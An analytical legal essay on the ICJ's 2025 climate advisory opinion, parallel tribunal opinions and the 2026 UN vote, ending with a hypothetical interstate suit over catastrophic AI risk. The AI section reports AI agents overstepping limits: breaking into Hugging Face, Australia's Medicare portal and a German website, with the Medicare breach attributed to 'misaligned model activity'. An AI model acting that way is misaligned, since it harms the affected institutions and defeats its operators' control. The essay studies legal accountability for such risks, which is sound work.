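In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Port Vila, Vanuatu, began lobbying Pacific governments to take climate change to the Court. They called themselves Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change. Like the World Court Project a generation earlier, they needed a state to act for them, and Vanuatu took up the idea in 2021. Health Policy Watch's *UN Backs Landmark ICJ Climate Crisis Ruling Defying US and Petrostates* describes the 18 months of diplomacy that followed. Palau had proposed a similar request in 2011, but it never reached a vote.

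Vanuatu assembled a core group of 18 states to draft the text. The group included Germany, New Zealand and Singapore as well as Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and Micronesia, which made it harder to dismiss the request as a quarrel between small islands and industrial countries. Vanuatu introduced the draft on 1 March 2023, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 29 March as resolution 77/276. The American delegate said diplomacy was a better way to make progress, but did not ask for a vote.

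The resolution contains two questions. Question (a) asks what obligations states have "to ensure the protection of the climate system and other parts of the environment" from greenhouse gases that humans emit, both for states and for present and future generations. Question (b) asks about the legal consequences for states that have caused significant harm to the climate system "by their acts and omissions". It wants to know those consequences with respect to two groups:

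- states, in particular small island developing states, which are "injured or specially affected by or are particularly vulnerable to" climate change because of their geography and level of development
- peoples and "individuals of the present and future generations" whom climate change affects

The drafters also told the Court to have "particular regard" to a list of legal sources that included the climate treaties, human rights treaties, the law of the sea, due diligence and the prevention of significant environmental harm. The broad list proved useful because several large emitters later argued that the climate treaties were the only relevant law.

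The Court first set an October 2023 deadline for written statements, then extended it to March 2024 after Vanuatu, its allies and several organisations asked for more time. Governments and organisations filed 91 statements, a record for an advisory case, according to the ICJ press release *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2024). Another 62 sets of comments followed that August. Nilufer Oral, who directs the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, reports that twelve of the 18 Pacific island states made written submissions. The judges also met a group of authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN-backed body that assesses climate science. At the hearings in December 2024, 96 states and 11 organisations spoke, more than in any other case in the Court's history (JusticeInfo's *The ICJ acts on climate change*).

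The Court gave its opinion on 23 July 2025, just under 28 months after the request. That is about a third of the time The Gambia waited for its judgment against Myanmar.

### A duty to prevent harm before it happens

In the ICJ's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), fourteen judges agreed on every point of the answer. Each party to the Paris Agreement must prepare, communicate and maintain a national plan for cutting emissions. This is an obligation of result, so a party without a plan is in breach however hard it tried. Carrying out the plan is an obligation of conduct, which a party meets by making its best efforts. The judges rejected some governments' view that the content of a plan is a matter for each state alone. Each plan must reflect the party's highest possible ambition, and together the plans must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

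Some participants argued that these treaties were a *lex specialis*, a set of special rules that displaces the general law. If the judges had agreed, a state outside the treaties might have owed very little, and the parties would have answered mainly to a compliance committee that the Paris Agreement describes as non-punitive. The judges found that the treaties did not conflict with the general law, and they saw no sign that the parties had meant to exclude it.

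The customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment therefore also applies, and it binds every state. It goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, Canada, whose fumes damaged farmland in Washington State. In 1941 arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. Some participants in the climate case wanted to limit the duty to direct cross-border harm. The judges replied that the Court's 1996 nuclear weapons opinion had already extended it to areas beyond any state's control.

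The duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has occurred. A court decides whether a risk is significant by considering the probability of the harm together with its severity, a test the judges took from the 2024 ITLOS opinion. The more probable and serious the harm, the more a state must do. On that wording, a small chance of an enormous disaster could trigger the duty. The judges did not have to decide that question, because they found that climate change was already causing significant harm.

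The judges accepted that the climate risk comes from the sum of emissions, not from any single power station or country. They held that a state must still prevent its part of the harm, even if one activity would be insignificant on its own.

In the judges' account, due diligence has several elements:

- A state must have legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcing them, and must keep watch over how the system works.
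- It must actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge the risk, as far as its capacity allows.
- It must take account of current international standards, including non-binding ones.
- The more wealth and administrative capacity it has, the more it must do, and the standard rises as its economy develops.
- It may not disregard plausible indications of a risk merely because the science is uncertain.
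- It must assess in advance the likely effects of particularly significant projects.
- It must sometimes notify and consult other states about activities it is planning.

A court should decide objectively whether a state has met this standard, so a government's own view that it has done enough is not decisive. But the elements of the standard leave much to argue about. For example, the judges said that a state without the resources to act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures, but also that limited means cannot excuse undue delay.

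For climate change, the judges called the standard "stringent". What diligence requires normally depends on each state's circumstances, but they thought they could set a general level here because the IPCC's reports had put the danger beyond dispute, and because every state contributes to it and suffers from it. This ties the strictness of the standard to scientific consensus. Where experts disagree about a hazard, a state would still have to heed plausible warnings, but a court would have less reason to call the standard stringent before examining what the state did.

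States also have a customary duty to co-operate. They need not conclude treaties, but they must try in good faith to agree on appropriate forms of collective action. The judges treated the customary duties as a standard for assessing whether existing treaties are still adequate.

The judges thought that a state that complies fully and in good faith with the climate treaties probably meets most of its customary duties, but not automatically all of them. A state outside the treaties can comply with customary law by co-operating in an equivalent way. If it does not, it bears "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies satisfy that law. The United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, is the obvious example.

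### Companies, causes and remedies

Some participants argued that states are not responsible for what private companies emit, but the judges looked at the government's own conduct. A government may commit a wrongful act by granting licences for fossil fuel exploration, subsidising fossil fuels or failing to limit what companies emit. The wrongful act is its failure to take appropriate action, not the emissions. Besides passing laws, the state must monitor public and private operators and enforce the rules against them.

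Causation matters only for reparation. Some participants said it could not be proved for a problem with so many sources, while others asked the judges to presume it. The judges rejected both positions. A claimant must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage, the same standard the Court applied in 2018 when Costa Rica claimed compensation from Nicaragua for damage to a wetland.

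In a climate case, the claimant would have to show that an event or trend, such as a series of floods, results from human-caused climate change, which scientists can often determine. The claimant would also have to show how much of the damage is attributable to the particular respondent. The judges pointed out that scientists can calculate each country's share of past and present emissions, but they did not explain how to convert that into a share of the damage, leaving that question to future cases. A government that wants money will find this the hardest part of its claim.

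The opinions were clearer that when many states are at fault, each injured state may separately invoke the responsibility of every wrongdoer and may proceed against one without the others. This bears on Judge Tomka's objection in the Marshall Islands cases that the Court could not fairly judge one nuclear power without hearing from the rest. Tomka joined the unanimous answer in 2025, but a respondent could still raise his objection because the passage concerns who is responsible, not whether the Court should hear a case while other major contributors are absent.

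A state in breach must keep performing its duty and end the wrongful conduct, which may mean revoking laws or administrative decisions. The judges added that a court with jurisdiction could order a party to the Paris Agreement to adopt an adequate national plan.

If there is damage, the responsible state may have to rebuild infrastructure or restore ecosystems. Where that is impossible, it must pay compensation. In exceptional cases, a court may award a lump sum when the evidence proves damage but not its exact extent. Satisfaction, a remedy for injury that money cannot measure, could be an apology or public education about climate change.

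### What an unharmed state may claim

The judges dealt with claims by unharmed states in paragraphs 439 to 443. They classed the customary duty as *erga omnes* because all states have a common interest in protecting "global environmental commons like the atmosphere and the high seas". They classed the treaty duties as *erga omnes partes*, citing the treaties' description of climate change as "a common concern of humankind". They also relied on Article 48 of the International Law Commission's text and on the Court's reasoning in Habré's case.

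Jackson and Paddeu (2026) observe in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations* that the Court had not previously put any environmental duty in either category. In its contentious cases since *Barcelona Traction*, it had applied the idea only to duties under treaties. Nicaragua's case against Germany is the only lawsuit so far that relies even partly on customary obligations *erga omnes*.

The judgment in Belgium's case had left open whether an unharmed state could sue over a customary duty. In the climate opinion, the judges came close to answering yes when they said that a non-injured state "may pursue a claim" over the breach of a collective obligation. A government can pursue a claim by diplomatic note instead of a lawsuit, and an advisory opinion does not bind the Court in a later case. Still, it would be surprising if the Court now turned away a state because it had suffered no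 damage and relied on custom instead of a treaty.

The opinion is less clear about which treaty duties an unharmed party can enforce. In paragraph 440 the judges described states' obligations under the climate treaties, without qualification, as *erga omnes partes*. In the next paragraph they spoke only of "the main mitigation obligations", meaning the duties to cut emissions. Jackson and Paddeu point out the narrower wording, which matters because wealthy parties also have duties to finance and assist poorer ones. If the narrower version is right, a party that needs no help itself could complain about another party's weak emissions plan but perhaps not about that party's failure to provide money.

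On remedies, the judges followed Article 48, so a non-injured state may seek reparation for others but not for itself. The order The Gambia won for the Rohingya confirmed that such states can seek reparation, though commentators sometimes shorten the rule to say they cannot.

The distinction between injured and non-injured states is hard to apply here because the judges also said that climate change affects every state. In a separate opinion, Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf criticised his colleagues for not deciding whether small islands, the poorest countries or others that suffer badly from rising seas and extreme weather count as injured under Article 42 of the Commission's text. An island that loses land to the sea would presumably qualify. It is unclear whether a country with somewhat hotter summers would qualify and could therefore claim compensation for itself.

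A claimant also needs the respondent's consent to jurisdiction. Article 14 of the 1992 climate convention, which also applies to the Paris Agreement, lets parties accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance by declaration, but hardly any have. The 170 parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, by contrast, accept compulsory procedures for many disputes when they join. The judges held that greenhouse gas emissions may count as pollution of the marine environment under that convention. A state seeking a binding ruling on another's emissions could therefore have a better chance before a law of the sea tribunal than before the Court, unless the other state was the United States, which has never joined the convention.

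### A treaty between two states

While Vanuatu was gathering support at the UN, two other island states found a way to reach an international tribunal with almost no help. The law of the sea convention does not expressly let the full ITLOS give advisory opinions. But Article 138 of the rules that the tribunal's judges adopted lets it answer a legal question if an international agreement related to the convention's purposes specifically provides for the request. The tribunal first gave such an opinion in 2015, for a fisheries commission of seven West African states.

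On 31 October 2021, as the UN climate conference opened in Glasgow, Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu signed a treaty creating the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law (COSIS). Together the two countries have little more than 100,000 people. The treaty took effect immediately, without further signatures, and authorised COSIS to request advisory opinions from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Other small island states could join, and COSIS had nine members by the time of the hearings.

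COSIS sent its request on 12 December 2022. China argued that the full tribunal had no power to give advisory opinions, but the tribunal unanimously decided that it had jurisdiction. In its opinion of 21 May 2024, it held that greenhouse gas emissions pollute the marine environment, that parties must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control this pollution, and that the standard of diligence is stringent. It also held that complying with the Paris Agreement does not by itself satisfy these duties.

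Two governments had thus created a way for nine to obtain a statement of the duties of all parties to the convention. The International Court of Justice then cited that statement repeatedly, including on the stringent standard and on weighing probability together with severity. COSIS also spoke at the Court's hearings.

Founding an organisation largely to request an advisory opinion gives a few states a power that the General Assembly can exercise only by majority. That is a fair objection, but the tribunal still decides whether to answer, and its opinion is not binding. The more serious limit is that COSIS could ask only about the law of the sea, so ITLOS could consider greenhouse gases only where they affect the oceans. The method also depends on Article 138 of the tribunal's rules. States cannot use it at the International Court of Justice, because the UN Charter specifies which bodies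 may request opinions there.

### Requests to the regional human rights courts

Any member of the Organization of American States can ask the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion on its own. Article 64 of the American Convention on Human Rights allows questions about that convention and other human rights treaties that apply in the region. Colombia and Chile made a joint request in January 2023 about states' duties in the climate emergency.

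In Advisory Opinion 32, adopted on 29 May 2025 and published that July, the Inter-American Court recognised a right to a healthy climate as part of the right to a healthy environment and required states to act with enhanced diligence. A narrow majority also held that the prohibition on causing irreversible damage to the balance of the planet's ecosystems is a peremptory norm, like the prohibition of genocide. The International Court of Justice did not make a similar finding in its own opinion that July, so the majority's finding has little support outside the region for now.

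Governments could not have asked the European Court of Human Rights the same question. The European Convention lets the Committee of Ministers request advisory opinions, but not about the content or scope of Convention rights. A separate protocol lets national supreme courts request them, but only in connection with a pending case. That is one reason climate change reached the European court through individuals and an association, who had to argue about victim status, while the Inter-American Court could answer in general terms.

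The protocol that created the African Court allows some organisations, as well as governments, to request advisory opinions. Verfassungsblog's *Anticipating a Climate Moment in Arusha* (2026) explains that the Pan African Lawyers Union relied on Article 4(1), which lets African organisations recognised by the African Union request an opinion. The court enforced this condition in 2017, when it declined a request from a Nigerian campaign group that lacked recognition. The lawyers' union had already obtained an opinion on vagrancy laws in 2020.

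The union filed its climate request on 2 May 2025 with the support of campaign groups including Natural Justice and Resilient40 (Climate Case Chart's *Request for an advisory opinion on the human rights obligations*). It asked the judges to interpret African human rights treaties, including the Kampala Convention on internally displaced people. The African Court later extended the deadline for submissions to 30 March 2026 (notice in *Advisory Opinion No. 001/2025*). The eleven judges should answer in 2027, according to allAfrica's *Le continent a-t-i un droit aux réparations climatiques ?* (2026).

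| Court | Who asked | Request | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITLOS | COSIS, an organisation of small island states | December 2022 | May 2024 |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | Colombia and Chile | January 2023 | May 2025 |
| International Court of Justice | UN General Assembly | March 2023 | July 2025 |
| African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights | Pan African Lawyers Union | May 2025 | Expected in 2027 |

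The three opinions given so far agree on the essentials. IGSD's *Three Highest Courts, One Message* (2026) points out that all three rely mainly on the IPCC and refer to the need for "deep, rapid, and sustained" cuts in emissions. Each later court could draw on the earlier opinions, so the three are not independent. But their agreement leaves a government that disputes the duty with no international court to cite in its favour.

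### The vote of May 2026

Vanuatu returned to the General Assembly with a resolution to follow up the Court's opinion. Its core group this time was Barbados, Burkina Faso, Colombia, Jamaica, Kenya, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, the Netherlands, Palau, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Singapore, according to the Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Consensus was no longer possible. The United States tried to have the text withdrawn (AP's *UN votes to support action on climate change despite U.S. opposition* (2026)), and the Assembly rejected two proposed amendments before voting on 20 May 2026.

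The resolution passed by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research organisation that reports on UN negotiations, lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The resolution calls the opinion "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and urges states to comply with their duties.

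The American representative objected that the resolution treated a non-binding opinion as if it created binding obligations, although governments disagreed about the Court's conclusions. She also thought that such a broad rule would interfere with each state's right to run its own energy policy. She is right that the opinion is not binding, but the judges said they were describing duties that already existed in treaties and custom, and those duties bind a state whether or not it accepts the judges' description. A government that denies these duties has to show where the description is wrong. Her energy policy objection is to the duty itself, since any duty to limit emissions restricts how a state may produce energy.

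The sponsors had to give assurances to win 141 votes. Vanuatu told the Assembly that the resolution neither assigned responsibility to any state nor competed with the climate treaties. The Secretary-General is to report in 2027 on ways to advance compliance, and the Assembly will return to the subject at its 2028 session. Climate Rights International's *Flawed Resolution Affirms Landmark ICJ Climate Opinion* (2026) welcomes the text but criticises the follow-up because it rules out any assessment of whether particular states are complying. The sponsors probably had to accept this limit to get such a large majority, but the follow-up still gives Vanuatu a scheduled occasion to raise the matter again.

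### How lawyers have used the opinion, and what they find missing

In October 2025 the Strasbourg Court cited the opinion in a case that Greenpeace Nordic and others brought over Norway's licences for Arctic oil exploration. It found no violation, but held that a state must assess the emissions from oil or gas production, including those from burning the fuel, before approving it. No state appears to have brought a case against another state that relies on the opinion.

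The International Law Commission has taken up the opinion faster. Papadaki (2026), in *In a general manner*, found references to it in all the Commission's current projects. A report on reparation uses it to discuss cases with many wrongdoers and many victims, and a report on due diligence cites it for the factors a court should consider. Courts often draw on the Commission's texts, as they did with Article 48, so this could be the opinion's most lasting influence. Papadaki notes, however, that the due diligence report refers to clear factors without quite establishing what they are.

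Question (b) asked about states that have caused significant harm and about small islands that suffer from it, but the judges chose to describe the legal consequences "in a general manner" for all states. They declined to identify any wrongdoer or to give specially affected states different remedies from other injured states. Yusuf thought this amounted to rewriting the question, because the Assembly had wanted to know what one group of countries owed another. Papadaki finds support for his view in the wording of the question and the history of the campaign.

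Judge Georg Nolte compared parts of the opinion to the Delphic oracle and wondered whether readers would mistake it for encouragement to litigate when politics fails. Tomka made the same comparison about a passage on sinking islands, in which the judges said that a state would not necessarily cease to be a state if it lost one of its constituent elements, such as its territory. He complained that they gave no reasons and suspected that brevity had helped them reach unanimity.

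Papadaki defends the opinion, arguing that its generality makes it a useful basis for later cases and for the Commission's work. The argument is persuasive for due diligence, where the elements can be applied to almost any country, but less so for the second question. Vanuatu and its allies already knew that a state must make reparation for wrongful damage. They learned from the opinion that causation can be proved, but not what would be enough to prove it for a particular cyclone or flood.

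The opinion also has only one paragraph on people who have to leave their homes. The judges said that climate change may drive people to seek safety abroad, and that states may not send them back if there are substantial grounds for believing they face a real risk of irreparable harm to their right to life. The judges took this test from the Human Rights Committee's decision on Ioane Teitiota, a man from Kiribati whom New Zealand had deported. Teitiota lost because the Committee thought Kiribati and other countries still had time to protect its people. The judges did not say how near or certain the danger must be before someone can resist removal, and the rule does not appear in the numbered conclusions at the end of the opinion.

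Dirar and Kysel (2026), in *An Opportunity for Leadership on Migrants' Rights*, look to the African Court to do more. The court is well placed to do so because the lawyers' union has asked it to interpret the Kampala Convention, which obliges states to protect people displaced within their own countries by climate change.

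## Could a state sue over AI risk?

After the climate opinion, a state that has suffered no damage can complain about a danger to the whole world if it can name a duty and find a respondent that has accepted a court's jurisdiction. No state appears to have brought such a complaint about artificial intelligence. Suppose that Costa Rica, which hosts no frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI systems), wants to bring the first one before any catastrophe has happened. It accuses another government of letting frontier developers release systems that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, or could act against their operators' instructions in ways that nobody can stop in time. It says the government neither makes the companies assess these dangers nor checks what they do.

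Costa Rica would be well placed to sue. It accepted the optional clause without reservations, and acceptance is reciprocal, so a respondent can rely on the claimant's reservations as well as its own. Poland, for example, excludes disputes about environmental protection, and any state that Poland sued could invoke that exclusion. Several governments also refuse to litigate with Commonwealth members. Costa Rica is not a member, unlike The Gambia, Mauritius and Vanuatu.

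### The duty to prevent harm abroad

No worldwide treaty deals with catastrophic AI risk, so Costa Rica would probably start with the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm. An article on Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that most international rules are general enough to cover new technologies. The Court took the same approach in 1996, when it applied the existing law of armed conflict to nuclear weapons.

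The respondent would object that the duty belongs to environmental law and concerns fumes and rivers. Costa Rica could answer with the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The Court held Albania responsible without finding that it had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody, and because no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori 2026) applies this principle to cyber operations and argues that it includes a duty to monitor, which would stop a government from pleading ignorance after choosing not to look.

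Recent incidents have also made it harder for regulators to claim they didn't know about the risk. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) lists several that became public that year. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by the American company OpenAI compromised Hugging Face, a developer of computational tools. Other agents took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for AI agents. Anthropic, another American developer, reported four incidents involving its own models. Regulators who follow the news now know that developers cannot always control their systems, though none of these incidents shows that a future failure would kill anyone.

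The International Law Commission finished a separate text in 2001 on preventing harm from hazardous activities. Its definition of risk includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which would help Costa Rica. But the text covers only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. Harm from a pathogen or a collapsed power grid would probably qualify. The respondent would argue that an AI system supplies only information, and that a criminal's own decision comes between the software and the deaths. That objection is serious, but in *Corfu Channel* the Court held Albania responsible for damage from mines that somebody else may have laid.

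It is uncertain whether this duty is *erga omnes* (owed to all states) when the danger comes from AI. In 2025 the Court relied on the common interest in shared parts of the environment, such as the atmosphere and the high seas, and AI systems are not part of that environment. Costa Rica could cite *Barcelona Traction*, where the Court considered the importance of the rights at stake, and argue that the survival of whole populations is important enough to qualify.

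Costa Rica might not need to win that argument. A government owes the duty of prevention at least to the states that its activities put at risk. An engineered pandemic would put Costa Rica and every other country at risk, so Costa Rica could sue on its own behalf. It would need the *erga omnes* category only if the danger threatened other countries but not Costa Rica. The Court may say more about unharmed states and customary law in Nicaragua's case against Germany, unless it accepts Germany's argument that it has no jurisdiction. Agence France-Presse's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026) reported that argument in September.

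### The right to life and the weapons treaties

Costa Rica could also rely on the right to life in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee said that a state must regulate activities on its territory, including those of companies, if they have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a case about a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, the Strasbourg Court held that the right to life requires governments to regulate and supervise dangerous activities.

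The Committee considers that every party to the Covenant has a legal interest in the others' compliance, which supports an obligation *erga omnes partes*. But the United States maintains that the Covenant does not protect people outside its territory. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons bind both countries. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) requires each party to take any necessary measures to prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) requires each party to prohibit people under its jurisdiction from making chemical weapons or helping others make them. All the parties share an interest in these duties, so after Belgium's case against Senegal the duties are very likely owed to all of them (*erga omnes partes*).

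A government would arguably breach these treaties if it let a company sell a system that the government knew would guide users through making nerve gas. It is much less clear that regulating general-purpose software too lightly would be a breach. Neither treaty covers a system that escapes human control if no such weapon is involved.

### Which governments have accepted the Court's jurisdiction

Seventy-four of the 193 UN members have accepted the optional clause, according to a UN budget document. The table draws on the UN's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*.

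| State | Optional clause | Terms that would affect an AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Gave notice of termination in October 1985 | No acceptance |
| China | Told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise the previous government's declaration of 1946 | No acceptance |
| France | Gave notice of termination in January 1974 | No acceptance |
| Israel | Gave notice of termination in November 1985 | No acceptance |
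| United Kingdom | Declaration of 2017 | Requires six months' written notice; excludes present and former Commonwealth members, claims substantially the same as earlier ones, and most claims connected with nuclear weapons |
| Canada | Declaration of 2023 | Requires six months' written notice; excludes Commonwealth members and matters that international law leaves entirely to Canada |
| Germany | Declaration of 2008 | Excludes disputes connected with sending forces abroad or with military use of German territory |
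| Netherlands | Declaration of 2017 | Excludes only disputes over events more than a hundred years old |
| India | Declaration of 2019 | Excludes present and former Commonwealth members, national security measures, and most disputes about treaties unless every party to the treaty takes part |

A small state once brought the United States before the Court in this way. The United States had accepted the optional clause in 1946. On 6 April 1984 it announced that its acceptance would no longer cover disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Three days later Nicaragua sued over American military and paramilitary activities against it, relying on both countries' declarations (International Court of Justice, 1984). The Court held that the change came too late, because the United States had promised to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance. Nicaragua won on the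 merits in 1986. By then the United States had stopped taking part in the case and had given notice to end its acceptance altogether.

Among the states in the table that accept the clause, the United Kingdom is the obvious respondent, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The government's legal adviser, Sally Langrish, cited Britain's acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction as proof of its support for the Court (*The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter*). Costa Rica would have to send a note clear enough to establish a dispute and give six months' notice, during which Britain could exclude disputes about AI, as it did those about nuclear weapons in 2017. Canada copied the notice requirement in 2023, and *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) argues that Canada's reservations together amount to an effective withdrawal.

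If Britain left its declaration unchanged, it would probably argue that the important decisions about DeepMind's systems are made in California by its parent company, and that the Court could not judge those decisions without the United States as a party. The *Monetary Gold* rule would not clearly support this argument, since Costa Rica would be complaining about Britain's own supervision of work done in London. Britain could also point to the public institute it has had since 2023 for testing advanced models. So the Court might well hear the case and find that Britain had been diligent enough.

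### Treaties that lead to the Court

Treaty clauses have played a greater role than the optional clause in bringing cases to the Court, according to *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019). However, these clauses offer little basis for a case over AI risk.

| Source of the duty | AI danger it could cover | Way to the Court |
|---|---|---|
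| Customary duty of prevention | Any significant harm abroad | Optional clause only |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Threats to life | No clause; a state may complain to the Human Rights Committee if both sides have accepted that procedure |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Help with biological weapons | No clause; a party may complain to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Help with chemical weapons | Only if both states agree |
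| Terrorist Bombings Convention (1997) | Help with attacks using explosives, toxins or pathogens | Article 20, but the United States and China have opted out |
| Genocide Convention | Deliberate use of AI to destroy a protected group | Article IX, but the United States and China have opted out |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | No clause |

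The Terrorist Bombings Convention is the least obvious candidate. Its definition of a lethal device covers those that release toxic chemicals or biological agents, and Article 15 obliges the parties to take all practicable measures against preparations on their territory for attacks. Costa Rica could argue that this includes stopping companies from selling a system that helps with such preparations. Britain and France have accepted Article 20, so this is one of the few ways to bring France before the Court. But Article 15 is aimed at people who plan attacks, and the judges would have to read it very broadly to cover a software company that intends no attack.

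In 1992, the United States agreed under the Covenant that other states could complain about it to the Human Rights Committee. Costa Rica could do so if it accepted the same procedure. The Committee could then try to mediate and, if that failed, publish a brief statement of the facts and the two governments' arguments, but it could not issue a ruling.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closest to the duty Costa Rica needs. Article 16 requires parties to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, taking account of how severe and probable the effects are. Each party must also consider whether to ban certain uses. Costa Rica can sign because it took part in the drafting. But under Article 29, parties that disagree about the convention are to negotiate or use "any other peaceful means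 of their choice", and the article does not mention a court.

The convention also has large gaps in its scope. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, explains how the negotiating context shaped its coverage of public authorities and private actors. The convention does not apply to national defence, and parties may exclude activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A claimant worried about what a system might do inside a laboratory would have to show that this exception applies.

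If Costa Rica and Britain both joined the convention, Costa Rica could try to enforce it through the optional clause, as Australia did with the whaling treaty. Britain's declaration excludes disputes that the parties have agreed to settle by another method. Article 29 of the convention leaves the method open, so it is probably not such an agreement.

### What Strasbourg adds

Only parties to the European Convention on Human Rights may bring a complaint under Article 33, so Costa Rica cannot. Iceland could bring one against any of the other 45 members of the Council of Europe, including France, which has no optional clause declaration.

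After the climate ruling of April 2024, Iceland could realistically complain only about the danger to people in France. That limit might not matter in practice, because a law that makes a developer safe enough for people in France also makes it safer for everyone else. But the procedure does not cover the United States or China, which are not parties, and a French law would apply to American and Chinese systems only when companies offered them in France.

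### Can a state breach the duty before the disaster?

In any court, the respondent would argue that no harm had occurred yet. At the International Court of Justice, it would cite the 2007 judgment in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*, under which a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs.

The Court treated this as a general rule of state responsibility and relied on Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's text, under which a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs. If the same rule applied to AI, Costa Rica could not establish a breach until the catastrophe happened.

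A state can win a claim over another state's failure to assess a risk, even without proving significant harm. In 2010 Costa Rica began to build a road beside the San Juan River, on its border with Nicaragua, without first carrying out an environmental impact assessment. Nicaragua sued. In December 2015 the Court found no proof that the road had caused significant harm, so it dismissed the claim that Costa Rica had breached its duty to prevent such harm. But it held that Costa Rica had breached a separate duty to assess the risk before starting work. Judge Joan Donoghue went further in a separate opinion, writing that a state that is careless at the planning stage can be responsible even if no other state suffers material damage.

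The 2025 climate opinion supports the same conclusion as Donoghue. *The ICT Bulletin Issue 2* (2025), from the Centre for International Law in Singapore, summarises the Court as holding that a breach of any of the obligations it identified is a wrongful act under the general law of state responsibility. Some of these are duties of conduct, which a government can breach today. By contrast, the Genocide Convention's duty to prevent genocide, as the Court interpreted it in 2007, is breached only if genocide occurs.

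The two positions can therefore coexist, and the application's wording would matter a good deal. If Costa Rica accused Britain of failing to prevent an AI catastrophe, it would invite the same answer as in 2007. Costa Rica would do better to allege that Britain had not required developers to assess particular dangers, had not monitored those dangers, and had not told other states about incidents that could affect them.

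A government could satisfy this narrower claim by demanding thorough assessments and then approving every system regardless. In its 2010 judgment in a case between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the Court left it largely to each state to decide what an assessment must contain. The remedy may also be modest. When Costa Rica built a road without the required assessment, Nicaragua received only a declaration that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully.

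### Urgency and evidence

A judgment on the merits could take most of a decade, so Costa Rica would want provisional measures. It would have to show that the Court probably had jurisdiction, that the rights it claimed were plausible, and that there was a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights before the final decision. A catastrophe is irreparable by definition, but Costa Rica would have trouble showing that the risk was real and imminent.

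The Court has granted such a request over a dangerous technology before. In June 1973 it ordered France not to conduct nuclear tests that deposited radioactive fallout on Australia or New Zealand, both of which had recorded fallout from earlier tests, but France went ahead with its tests. In 2006 the Court refused to stop work on the mills in Uruguay because Argentina had not shown that construction threatened the river with irreparable damage, and neither mill was due to start operating for at least a year.

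At present, an AI claim would resemble Argentina's more than Australia's. Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the judges have no equivalent of the reports that put climate change beyond dispute. The Court's slowness would help Costa Rica a little, because the test covers everything that might happen before the final judgment, and AI systems could change a great deal in seven years.

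Developers, and perhaps the respondent government, would hold most of the useful evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inferences because Albania had exclusive control of the territory where the mines lay. Costa Rica could ask for the same treatment if Britain refused to disclose test results. It could also ask for interim orders requiring Britain to preserve records of safety tests and incidents, report on how it supervised developers, and ensure that companies assessed new systems before release. The judges would find such orders easier to justify than a halt to development.

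### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia has already suffered a small injury of the kind Costa Rica fears. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI took months to disclose the breach (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The agent may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

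Australia would have standing, because any obligation breached would be one owed to Australia itself. It would still need to specify what the United States had done wrong, and the simplest claim is that the United States violated Australian sovereignty. But a private company's conduct normally counts as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. Nothing suggests that the United States did so here, and OpenAI attributes the incident to "misaligned model activity", according to the same EJIL: Talk! post.

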